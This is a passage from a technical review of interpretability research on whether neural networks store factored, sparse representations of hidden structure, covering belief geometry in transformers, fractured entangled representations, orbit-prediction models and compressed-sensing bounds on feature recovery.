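Earlier experiments by the same researchers showed that transformers trained on a single process of this kind reproduce the shape formed by beliefs about that process. *simplex progress report july 2025* (2025) explains that for Mess3, the points form a fractal inside the triangle. This arrangement, called belief geometry, appears in the residual stream, the activations to which each layer adds its output. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* describes part of the mechanism. In a one-layer transformer, attention carries out a partial version of the belief update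 for many positions in parallel, and in deeper transformers, later layers refine the result.

### Two ways to store five beliefs

With five processes, a network could store its beliefs in two quite different ways. A joint representation assigns a probability to every combination of hidden states. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so this takes 243 − 1 = 242 dimensions. A factored representation stores one belief per process, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. (The Bloch Walks have no list of three states, but they add the same number of dimensions in both cases.)

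The factored representation loses nothing if the parts are conditionally independent given the tokens so far. This means that the probability of any combination of states is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(s₁, …, s₅ | tokens) = P(s₁ | tokens) × … × P(s₅ | tokens).

A factored representation, which stores a separate belief about each part of the data, loses information when the parts are dependent. For example, someone might know that two coins show the same face, but not which face. The joint belief gives probability 0.5 to two heads and 0.5 to two tails. The separate beliefs give each coin a probability of 0.5 for heads, just as they would for two unrelated coins, so they can't show that the coins match.

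Parts can be conditionally independent even if they influence one another. In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain, so that each one's rules depended on the symbol the previous one emitted. The token contains all five symbols, so a predictor that has learned the code can determine which rules applied at each step and still update the five beliefs separately.

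### What the trained transformers did

Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95 percent of the variance in a transformer's activations. This number fell below 10 early in training and then settled at 11, whereas a joint representation would have needed 136. The transformers used the factored form even when they were up to 480 dimensions wide, more than enough for all 242 dimensions of the joint form. The chain of dependent processes gave a similar result of about 10 dimensions. In both experiments, a linear readout recovered all five beliefs accurately.

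Beliefs can be read out successfully even if they share directions, so Shai and colleagues also measured how much the parts' subspaces overlap. To find each subspace, they varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four sequences fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activations moved. By the same 95 percent standard, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and the activations from all five experiments together filled 12 dimensions. If the parts had shared many directions, the sum would have been much larger than the combined dimension, as it was before training.

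Adding up dimensions can't establish that subspaces are perpendicular. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) also fill two dimensions together, though they are only 45 degrees apart. Shai and colleagues therefore measured the angles as well, using

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2

for two planes, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between them. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular planes and 1 for identical ones. During training it fell sharply for all ten pairs of parts, but only when the comparison used the two main directions of each part, which carry most of the belief.

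The number of dimensions is the more surprising result. Two random planes in 480 dimensions have an average overlap of 2/480, or about 0.004, so planes in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular unless something aligns them. But a random arrangement wouldn't compress the activations to 11 dimensions.

The separation was already present in the token embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector before the first layer. A part with three symbols needs two dimensions to tell them apart, and a part with four needs three. Three parts of the first kind and two of the second therefore need 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions, and the trained embedding had about 12 of appreciable size. Different dimensions distinguished the symbols of different parts. The network had learned from the sequences alone to represent its 432 tokens as combinations of five symbols, one from each part.

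### When the parts are not quite independent

Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones so that representing the parts separately would make predictions less accurate. Because a predictor can't distinguish the genuine tokens from the random ones, its estimates of the parts depend on one another.

Suppose there are two parts, each equally likely to be high or low. A new token, if genuine, would raise the probability of "high" to 0.9 for both. But there is a 50 percent chance that the token is random, in which case both probabilities should stay at 0.5. Averaging the two cases gives the joint belief:

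| First part | Second part | Joint belief | Product of the separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| High | Low | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Low | High | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Low | Low | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Each part is high with probability 0.70. But if the first part is high, the token was probably genuine, so the probability that the second part is high rises to about 0.76. A factored representation does not capture this dependence.

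Shai and colleagues trained transformers with between 0 and 50 percent of the tokens randomized. At every noise level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 percent noise, they stayed close to the factored form. With more noise, they slowly spread into further dimensions, and the transformers' predictions improved. Even at the highest noise levels, the final spread was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

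In one version of the abstract, Shai and colleagues attribute the early collapse to "an inductive bias toward factoring at the cost of fidelity", meaning that transformers tend to learn the factored form even when it predicts less well. Another version mentions only the gradual expansion. The weaker wording seems safer. In the example with two parts, the token supplies about 0.26 bits, and the separate beliefs retain 0.24 of them. If training picks up the largest improvements first, a network would pass through the factored form on its way to the joint one even without a bias toward factoring.

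Recurrent networks showed a weaker tendency to factor. A simple recurrent network of width 32 needed about 10 dimensions to capture 95 percent of the variance, while one of width 64 needed about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, already used extra dimensions at width 32. The five beliefs were still linearly readable in all of these networks, and all were closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

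Recurrent networks can also learn joint beliefs about several hidden variables when the task requires it. Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, built a task in which hidden variables interact to produce the observations. The paper defines "factorization regret" as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the belief of an ideal joint observer and that of an observer who updates each variable separately. The separate observer sometimes became confident in a wrong answer as evidence accumulated. Fully trained LSTMs matched the joint observer's accuracy. Echo state networks, in which the recurrent weights stay random and only the readout learns, did no better than the separate observer. Schwarcz trained both kinds of network directly on the joint observer's beliefs, so the result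 shows what they can learn from those targets but leaves open what they would learn from next-token prediction alone.

### Why separation was easy here

The transformers in the five-process experiments had no need for superposition. Even the narrowest had 48 dimensions, nearly five times as many as the factored form requires. All five parts were also active at every step, which makes them poor candidates for sharing dimensions. Language models probably have to represent many more parts, with few active at once. A thousand Mess3 processes would need 2,000 dimensions in factored form, and the experiments don't show how a network with only 500 would represent them.

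Shai and colleagues nevertheless think the hypothesis plausibly extends to larger models. They see it as a reason for optimism against the fracture hypothesis, which holds that training scatters a single regularity over many places. Their main argument is that the joint form quickly becomes impossible as the number of parts grows. For 20 parts with three states each, it takes nearly 3.5 billion dimensions, while the factored form takes 40. This is a good reason to think no network stores a full joint belief about a complicated world. But a network can also store a few parts jointly, let others overlap and drop the rest, and we can't tell from the argument which of these compromises training will produce.

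A factored representation also doesn't have to be visible in single neurons. In Saha and colleagues' terms, the finding is evidence of orthogonal modularity, not unit-level modularity.

Within each plane, the code is dense. A belief such as (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) uses all three corners of its triangle and changes with almost every token. All five planes contribute to every activation, and a point inside a triangle has no natural description as a few active directions. This conflicts with the sparsity that sparse autoencoders assume.

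The directions from the triangle's centre to its corners are 120 degrees apart, like those of the three colours that Ivanitskiy and colleagues squeezed into two dimensions. The colours' directions overlapped because there were too few dimensions, whereas the directions in a belief overlap because the three probabilities must add up to 1, so evidence for one state is evidence against the others. Adding dimensions wouldn't remove this second kind of overlap. Shai and colleagues conclude that researchers were wrong to assume that a network with enough dimensions would make all its concepts perpendicular.

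### Finding the parts without being told

Shai and colleagues needed to know the true parts to find the subspaces. They trained their readouts on the correct beliefs, and their other method required them to vary one process while holding the rest fixed. Neither is possible for the unknown parts of ordinary text.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) tried to find the parts without such help. He trained a transformer with 128 dimensions on a nearly identical mixture of three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, again with 432 tokens. He then fitted a sparse autoencoder with 256 directions to the activations and sorted these directions into groups that each lay close to a common subspace. Five of the six groups each matched a different process. The activity of a matched group explained between 31 and 89 percent of the variance in the corresponding belief,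 and 61 percent on average.

This result is promising for a method that doesn't use the true parts, but Levinson reports it for the best of many settings, and that setting would be harder to identify without the true beliefs.

Levinson also found signs of entanglement. Whenever he plotted the directions of greatest variance that best displayed one process, at least one other process was visible in the same plot. This is compatible with the perpendicular subspaces that Shai and colleagues found, because the directions of greatest variance can mix two parts that lie in perpendicular planes if the parts vary by similar amounts. The two networks also differed in training and in the layer examined, so we can't tell from the plots alone how separate the parts were.

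### Tests on pretrained models

Pretrained image models partly separate the concepts in an image. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, studied images that differ in a few known concepts, such as shape, size and colour. If a representation is a sum of one vector per concept, then n × k vectors are enough to describe all nᵏ combinations of k concepts with n values each. Within the directions that linear classifiers use to read the concepts, such sums explained 40 to 60 percent of the variance in models such as CLIP and DINO, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. The average similarity between directions for different concepts was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

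Uselis and colleagues also suggest why factoring might arise. Suppose linear classifiers learn two-valued concepts from a limited set of combinations. If they then classify every other combination correctly, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they learned from, the representation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the changes caused by different concepts must be perpendicular. Real classifiers meet this requirement only roughly, but models with more additive representations tended to be better at recognizing concepts in new combinations, which suggests that the partial factoring is useful.

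For language, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tests whether a transformer tracks a hidden variable in its training text. Jerpelea nudged a language model's activations in one of eight directions while it wrote ordinary text. The active direction changed from time to time, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text partly tracked the active direction. A linear readout explained 49 percent of the variance in the ideal belief about which direction was active, compared with 41 percent for a transformer trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, so only a small part of the success depended on learning the ring. Because the experiment planted only one variable, it can't test whether transformers represent several variables in separate subspaces.

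Levinson applied his method to Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, and selected 13 groups of directions that seemed to form triangles or tetrahedra. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single direction did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. For one of the five, which seemed to track grammatical person, changing the activations also changed the generated text as expected. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Even if all five groups encode beliefs, it remains to be shown that the things they track are independent parts of language.

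A study of Llama-3.2, another open language model, tested directly whether two variables add up. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the model long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the model inferred the distribution's mean μ and standard deviation σ. When one of these varied and the other stayed fixed, the activations moved along a smooth curve. If the two had separate subspaces, the activations for any combination would be

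c(μ, σ) = c₀ + u(μ) + v(σ),

where c₀ is a reference point and u and v are the movements along the two curves. The positions predicted in this way did not match the real ones. This counts against a simple additive split in a pretrained model, but only weakly against the factored world hypothesis. The mean and standard deviation are not conditionally independent, because the same list of numbers leaves more doubt about the mean when the spread is large.

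The closest test so far had mixed results. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) examines pretrained language models on contexts in which several variables change independently. The variables' representations combined additively, but their subspaces were not perpendicular, and each subspace carried some information about the other variables. A suitable linear map can still separate additive parts that are not perpendicular. However, switching off one variable by deleting all activity along its direction would damage the representation of another. For example, if two parts lie along (1, 0) and (1, 1), deleting all activity along (1, 1) would also remove half of the squared length of anything written along (1, 0).

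## Evidence that training scatters one regularity over many places

A face is nearly symmetric, so a short description can cover the left half and add that the right half mirrors it. A network that draws the face could use the same shortcut, or it could compute the two halves separately and produce the same picture. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that networks trained towards a fixed goal tend to compute such matching parts separately. If their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is right, a network can reproduce the regularities of a sparse world without having any part that corresponds to them.

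### Fractured and entangled

The hypothesis concerns two faults. A representation is fractured if the network computes the same thing in several disconnected ways, each in a different context; it might, for example, have one circuit for counting bricks and another for counting apples. A representation is entangled, in this sense, if things that should be independent affect one another. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an image generator in which changing someone's hair colour also changes the foliage behind them. They call a representation with neither fault "unified" and "factored".

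Suppose the brightness of an image at horizontal position x should be |x|, so that it is dark in the middle and equally bright on both sides. One network computes |x| in a single neuron and multiplies it by a weight c = 1. Another produces the same image by computing a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), with a = b = 1. In the first network, raising c to 1.5 brightens both sides equally, and the image stays symmetric for any value of c. The second network's image is symmetric only because a and b happen to be equal, so raising a alone to 1.5 brightens only the right side.

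A network can keep different functions separate and still learn the same function more than once. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber found this pattern in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). They froze trained networks and searched for the weights that each one needed for a particular function. Different functions often relied on different weights, but so did two instances of the same function, such as adding two separate pairs of numbers, for which the networks used largely different weights.

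### Networks whose neurons are pictures

This kind of duplication is hard to see in a large network, because nobody can inspect a neuron's response to every possible input. Kumar and colleagues therefore studied networks that each draw a single image. Such a network receives the coordinates of one pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel draws the image. Each hidden neuron's activations also form a picture, which shows the neuron's response to every input.

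Many networks of this kind came from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then randomly changed the networks behind those images to produce the next 15. The networks began very small and gained neurons and connections over many generations. There was no target image, and visitors could continue from images that others had published.

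Kumar and colleagues took three evolved networks, which drew a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote each in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained networks with the same layers to reproduce each image, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, the standard training method. After 100,000 steps, the trained skull looked the same as the evolved one.

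In the hidden layers of the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and later neurons showed the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the left and right sides did not match in any of the 12 layers before the output. Its neurons showed irregular patches and fine ripples that combined into a skull only at the end.

Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained networks mostly distorted the image and broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples they published, but they also released the full set.

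### Could the comparison be misleading?

These networks use unusual activation functions, including sines and bell curves. A bell curve of x is symmetric around zero, so a single neuron can make everything that depends on it symmetric. These functions make a unified solution easier to build, but they don't explain why training missed it, because the trained networks had the same functions available. Kumar and colleagues also trained networks with only ReLUs. The neurons in those networks showed skull shapes, but also fine irregular patterns that later layers had to cancel.

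The trained network might still be well organized, but along axes that don't match its neurons. In the example with two ReLUs, the sum of the neurons is |x|, so one rotated axis is symmetric. Kumar and colleagues checked the principal components of the activations and found only slightly more order. When they also changed the weights along random directions, the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one became distorted.

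The random sweeps show a real difference between the networks, but they can't rule out a hidden factored layout. If a layer keeps several independent quantities in perpendicular subspaces, a random direction will usually change all of them at once. Separating them requires the right axes, which a random choice is very unlikely to find. The evolved skull passes this test because nearly everything in it is symmetric, which is a stronger property than being factored.

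The hardest difference to interpret is that people guided the evolution. People like symmetry, and the skull's ancestors became symmetric within the first few dozen steps, long before any of them looked like a skull. Later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent instead trained a network to match the finished skull from the start. The two procedures differ in who judged the images, the order in which features appeared, whether the network grew and whether there was a target.

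An older experiment by Woolley and Stanley, which Kumar and colleagues cite, separates some of these differences. It used the same evolutionary algorithm but replaced human choices with Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. This suggests that aiming at a target matters more than gradient descent, although larger networks aren't necessarily fractured.

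*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human visitors with vision-language models, which process both images and text. In each run, the models published 2,000 images without being given a target. With the default settings, the images were less varied than those made by people, scoring 0.614 on a measure of visual variety, compared with 0.681 for the human archive and 0.612 for random choices. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but 10 to 20 percent of the images were then uninterpretable noise.

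This replication could help show whether unified networks require human taste. But Earle and colleagues studied the images and their ancestry and did not report what the hidden neurons looked like, so the question remains open.

### Organized networks from gradient descent

Gradient descent can produce more organized image networks under some conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) began with a dense trained network, found pairs of neurons in the same layer with nearly identical pictures, deleted one neuron from each pair and retrained the rest. Repeating this reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons had clearer pictures, many of them symmetric.

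The organization depended on which connections remained, not just on how many. When Do and colleagues used three standard pruning methods to reach the same number of weights, they found no comparable organization. They also kept the wiring of an evolved network and retrained its other weights from random values. With suitable settings, some neurons became symmetric, but the result was fragile.

Do and colleagues also varied the number of layers by up to three in either direction, keeping the training and pruning the same. Each image had a best depth, and organization fell off quickly in shallower and deeper networks. More complex images tended to need more layers, but the relationship was noisy.

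Their measure of organization needs some caution. They changed each nonzero weight slightly, redrew the image and asked a vision-language model whether it still showed, say, a skull. The score is the fraction of weights for which the answer was yes. Both a weight that controls the mouth and a weight that has almost no effect on anything would pass, so the score measures how robust the image is. The claim that the network is built from meaningful parts depends more on the neuron pictures.

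Do and colleagues also argue mathematically that organized solutions make up a smaller share of all solutions as networks get wider. They add that, at the ideal size, gradient descent has essentially no other solution to find, but their calculations don't support this. Their upper bounds on the organized share at that size are about 5 percent for a target made of two parts and 0.3 percent for one made of three.

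A single network trained to draw three images and pruned in the same way showed no such organization. Three images may be too few for training to favor shared parts, but the result is discouraging for larger models because a language model has to do vastly more than three things with one set of weights.

### Training for regular activations

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to prevent fracture during training. They trained a second network alongside the main one to compress the main network's activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them from those numbers. The main network then minimized

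total loss = task error + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this penalizes irregular ones. The method rescales the activations first, so the main network can't reduce the penalty just by making them smaller. The compressor learns only from the activations that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular patterns and stop penalizing them.

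For the Picbreeder butterfly, one version compressed each neuron's 65,536-pixel picture into two numbers. The best networks had many more symmetric neurons than ordinary training produced, but the results varied with the random starting weights, and the butterfly's small body came out slightly worse. Many of the regular neurons were near-duplicates, so regular activations do not guarantee that a network computes each thing only once.

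Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether the method helps a network generalize. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. In a typical run, the transformer fitted its training problems within 1,000 steps but failed on nearly all the others for tens of thousands more, before suddenly getting them right. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

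The table shows the median number of steps, over eight runs, before the transformer solved at least 99 percent of the problems it had not trained on. All the runs also used weight decay, which is known to speed up grokking. Attention weights determine how much one position in the input draws on another.

| What the second network compressed | Median steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 1 |
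| Each neuron's activations across problems | 48,000 | 2.04 |
| Each layer's activations on one problem | 31,000 | 3.16 |
| Each layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 7.54 |
| Each attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 12.25 |

The speed-up of about 12 times came from making attention more regular. The version closest to the butterfly experiment, which made individual neurons more regular, only halved the number of steps. Without weight decay, the fastest version cut the median number of steps from 1,255,000 to 11,000, a speed-up of about 114 times. However, two of its eight runs did not generalize within four million steps, while all eight runs without the compressor did.

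Some of the benefit may come from any pressure to use fewer dimensions. A compressor with fixed random weights gave about a threefold speed-up in one version, though it prevented most runs from generalizing in another. The experiment shows that this kind of pressure can help a network find a general rule, but Sheppard and colleagues did not measure whether the faster transformers were less fractured.

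### Signs of fracture in language models

Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers. It gave the right total in all three attempts. When they replaced the items with three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it was wrong all three times. They take this as evidence that the model used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 answered correctly in both cases. It may have merged the procedures, or it may have learned enough separate ones to handle both sets of objects. We can't determine which from correct answers alone.

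Studies of a model's internal computations are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained on the board game Othello, which found many narrow rules. One applied only when a player had just moved on A4 and squares B4 and C4 were occupied. This is a clear case of fracture, because the same pattern elsewhere on the board would need further rules, while a person would learn a single rule for the whole board.

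The arithmetic example is less convincing. The language model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the rough size of the answer. But using several approximate steps would be fracture only if the model used different steps for different sums, such as one set for sums about chickens and another for sums about pencils.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Fracture splits a regularity into pieces, but a predictor might also lack the regularity altogether. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance in new orbits. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

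F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues tested the network by training it further on a related task, without looking inside it. If it had organized its predictions around Newton's law, it should have learned to predict forces correctly from limited data. After training on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different wrong formulas, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true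 masses, positions and velocities.

The transformer may have failed partly because it lacked information about each planet's mass. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is proportionally harder to accelerate, so its orbit hardly depends on its own mass. The planet's acceleration can therefore be worked out from the positions, but they give little information about the force on it. Even a network that had learned Newton's law perfectly might get the forces wrong. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could work out from the positions. The five different formulas also don't prove that the network contained five laws, since a search for formulas can fit poor predictions in many ways.

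Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap with Othello. They trained networks to predict legal moves, then trained them further to output the whole board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks had kept enough information to predict the next move, which did not require knowing the complete position.

### Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's forces

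*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with the planets to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring positions were therefore as unrelated as those for distant ones. After training, a linear readout of the bins' vectors explained only 86 percent of the variance in the true coordinates. A network that represents position this poorly would struggle to calculate distances, let alone forces.

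Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates. They added noise to the past positions during training, which made the transformers more tolerant of their own small errors. What the transformers learned then depended on how many past positions they received. With two positions, a linear readout of the force had an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the quantities that define the orbit's ellipse could be read with an R² of about 0.998.

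Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and follow it forward. This averages out noise, and the transformers with more positions did predict more accurately.

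The readout of the force is weaker evidence than it looks. Rearranging the equation gives

a(t) ≈ (r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)) / Δt²,

so the acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of three positions. Any layer that contains the two inputs and a good prediction of the next position will allow a linear readout of the force, whether or not the network used the force to make the prediction. Liu and colleagues read these values but did not change them to see whether the predictions followed.

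Their result still changes how we should interpret the original failure. Like Newton's law, an ellipse is a short description of an orbit, and it is complete for a single planet around a fixed sun. A network that fits ellipses has therefore learned a sparse regularity, though not the one Vafa and colleagues tested for. Newton's law has the advantage of also applying to situations outside the training data, such as two planets that pull on each other.

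### Can both findings be right?

The fracture hypothesis is compatible with the finding that transformers represented five independent processes in separate subspaces. That finding concerned whether different parts stay apart, while fracture concerns whether a network reuses the same function. Three of the five processes followed identical rules. The transformers could have updated all three with one shared mechanism or with three copies of it, and their beliefs about each process would have occupied separate planes either way. A network that kept the processes apart but learned the same rules three times would match what Csordás and colleagues found. Checking whether the same weights update all three processes would distinguish a shared mechanism from separate copies.

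The training data also differed. An image network trains on every pixel it will ever have to draw, so nothing in its training penalizes it for computing the two halves separately. The transformers could not learn their data case by case, because 432 possible tokens give more than 10²¹ sequences of eight tokens, and nearly all the sequences a transformer receives are new. Separating the parts lets a transformer apply what it has learned about one part regardless of the state of the others.

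A transformer also has some reuse built in. It applies the same weights at every position in a sequence, so a rule learned at one position is largely available at the others. The networks that Kumar and colleagues trained have no comparable link between the left and right halves of an image.

Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount of data could explain the mixed evidence from language models. Representations of topics with many examples may become unified, while those of rare topics remain fractured. Grokking fits this idea, since it takes many more steps when there are fewer training examples. Kumar and colleagues propose a simple test in which one network is trained to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and so on, to see whether its neurons become symmetric.

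### What fracture would mean for recovery

If a network never formed a sparse law, no method can read that law out of its activations or weights. Someone could still fit Newton's law to the orbits the network predicts, but the law would come from that person, who could have fitted it to the original data in the same way.

A fractured regularity is a less extreme case, because the pieces are in the network. An accurate decomposition of the network trained to draw the skull might list one part that draws the left eye and another that draws the right. A researcher could notice that the two parts do the same job and replace them with a single rule, but that rule would describe the skull better than it describes the network, so a method that always returned it would be wrong about how the network works.

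Because training can scatter one regularity over many places, a failed search for it is hard to interpret. If researchers find a jumble where they expected a simple law, their method may have missed the law, the network may have learned a different one, or there may be only a jumble. Sheppard and colleagues complain that researchers tend to assume the first explanation. Testing the method on networks built to contain a known law can help separate these cases, because if it fails there, the method is at fault.

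## What mathematics guarantees about recovering hidden features

Theorems can help explain why a search for a network's features failed, because they give conditions that guarantee success and conditions that rule it out.

Recovering hidden features is much harder when the feature directions are unknown. Someone who knows the directions only has to work out the features' values on each input. Anyone interpreting a language model has only a collection of activation vectors, so they have to find the directions as well.

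Most of the theorems assume that a layer of m neurons represents n features linearly, with activations h = Wf. The pattern f lists the feature values, and the columns of W are the feature directions. A pattern is k-sparse if at most k of its values are nonzero.

### Patterns that no decoder can tell apart

A decoder is any procedure that takes an activation vector and returns feature values. If two different patterns of feature values produce the same activation vector, no decoder can recover both, however much computing power it has.

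The three colours in two dimensions show how this happens. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red with brightnesses (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with brightnesses (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same activation vector, (1/3, 0). The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three brightnesses doesn't change the activation vector. But adding a positive amount makes all three brightnesses nonzero. If at most two are ever nonzero, two sets of brightnesses can't differ in this way, so the activation vector determines all three.

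If Wf = Wf′, then W(f − f′) = 0, and the difference of two k-sparse patterns has at most 2k nonzero values. All k-sparse patterns therefore have different activation vectors exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. The colours fail this condition for k = 2, and their patterns stay distinct only because brightness cannot be negative. If it could, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) would have the same activation vector.

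A layer with m neurons has at most m independent directions, so the test requires m to be at least 2k. Random directions almost always pass when m is that large. Two neurons per active feature can therefore be enough to distinguish all the patterns, whether there are a thousand possible features or a billion.

However, patterns that differ a lot may have activation vectors that differ only in a distant decimal place. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use a stronger condition that excludes this. For some fixed γ > 0, it requires

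|Wv| ≥ γ|v| for every v with at most 2k nonzero values.

If two k-sparse patterns have activation vectors within δ of each other, the patterns are within δ/γ of each other, so small errors in the activations cause only small errors in the recovered pattern.

### Reading values when we know the directions

Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed compressed sensing in the 2000s to recover sparse signals from few measurements. One standard method considers every pattern that would produce the observed activation vector and picks the one with the smallest total size:

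minimize |f₁| + … + |fₙ| subject to Wf = h.

Computers can solve this problem efficiently. Its solution recovers every k-sparse pattern exactly if the directions are suitable and the width m is at least on the order of k log(n/k). Random directions are suitable with high probability.

Yellow light, with red and green at full brightness, shows what the optimization adds. The ReLU readout described earlier returned red and green at half strength because it computes each colour separately, so interference from one lowers the value of the other. The optimization instead finds a combination of colours that reproduces the whole activation vector. The patterns without negative values that do this are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for t ≥ 0. Their total, 2 + 3t, is smallest at t = 0, so the optimization returns the correct pattern, (1, 1, 0).

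A single linear map can't do as well. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how wide a layer must be if one fixed linear map has to read every feature to within ε on every k-sparse pattern with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of the order of k² log n is enough, and that a width of the order of

(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

is necessary, as long as k is small compared with n. For a million features with 20 active, this gives about 1,400, compared with about 220 for the optimization, before multiplying by constants. The linear map copes well with many possible features but badly with many active ones.

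The required number of dimensions, m, grows as k² because of the worst case. Interference from k features typically grows as √k, but for some combinations of features the overlaps all add up instead of cancelling, and interference grows as k. Keeping the total below ε then requires each overlap to be below about ε/k. By the Welch bound, overlaps among many directions can't be much smaller than 1/√m, so m must be at least on the order of k²/ε².

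This argument assumes that the network reads each feature along the same direction it writes it, but it doesn't have to. If two features have directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), dot products with (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover them perfectly despite the overlap. Features interfere little when each one's reading direction is nearly perpendicular to the others' writing directions. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's own reading and writing directions can even be almost perpendicular, so it may be a mistake to ask which is the feature's true direction.

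To prove the lower bound for any choice of reading vectors, Garg and colleagues put the dot products of all n reading vectors with all n writing directions into a square table. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most m. Noga Alon had shown that such a table must have large entries off the diagonal if its rank is low. Applying this result to every large subset of the features, they find one feature that has large overlaps with at least 2k others. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input with the corresponding k features active makes the reading of the first feature wrong.

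Adding a constant and a ReLU to the linear map doesn't help. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for on/off features, even when each readout only has to detect whether its feature is on. The networks of Guo and colleagues, which read their features through a ReLU, needed a width only roughly proportional to the number of active features, but they received random inputs and were allowed to fail on unlucky combinations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this allowance makes a large difference. For suitable directions and on/off features, a ReLU readout identifies the active features with high probability when up to about m/log n of them are active at random. With random directions, they guarantee correct readouts for every combination only up to about √(m/log n) active features. For 4,096 neurons and a million features, these formulas give about 300 and 17 active features.

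The next layer of a network applies only one linear map and one nonlinearity to its input, while a researcher can run an optimization for as long as necessary. The researcher may therefore be able to recover feature values that the next layer can't use directly.

### Finding the directions

In dictionary learning, we have many activation vectors h and look for one matrix W and a sparse pattern f for each vector such that h = Wf. Without the sparsity requirement, many answers would fit, because WM⁻¹ and Mf give the same activation vectors for any invertible M. But multiplying by M usually destroys sparsity, so requiring every pattern to be sparse can leave only one answer.

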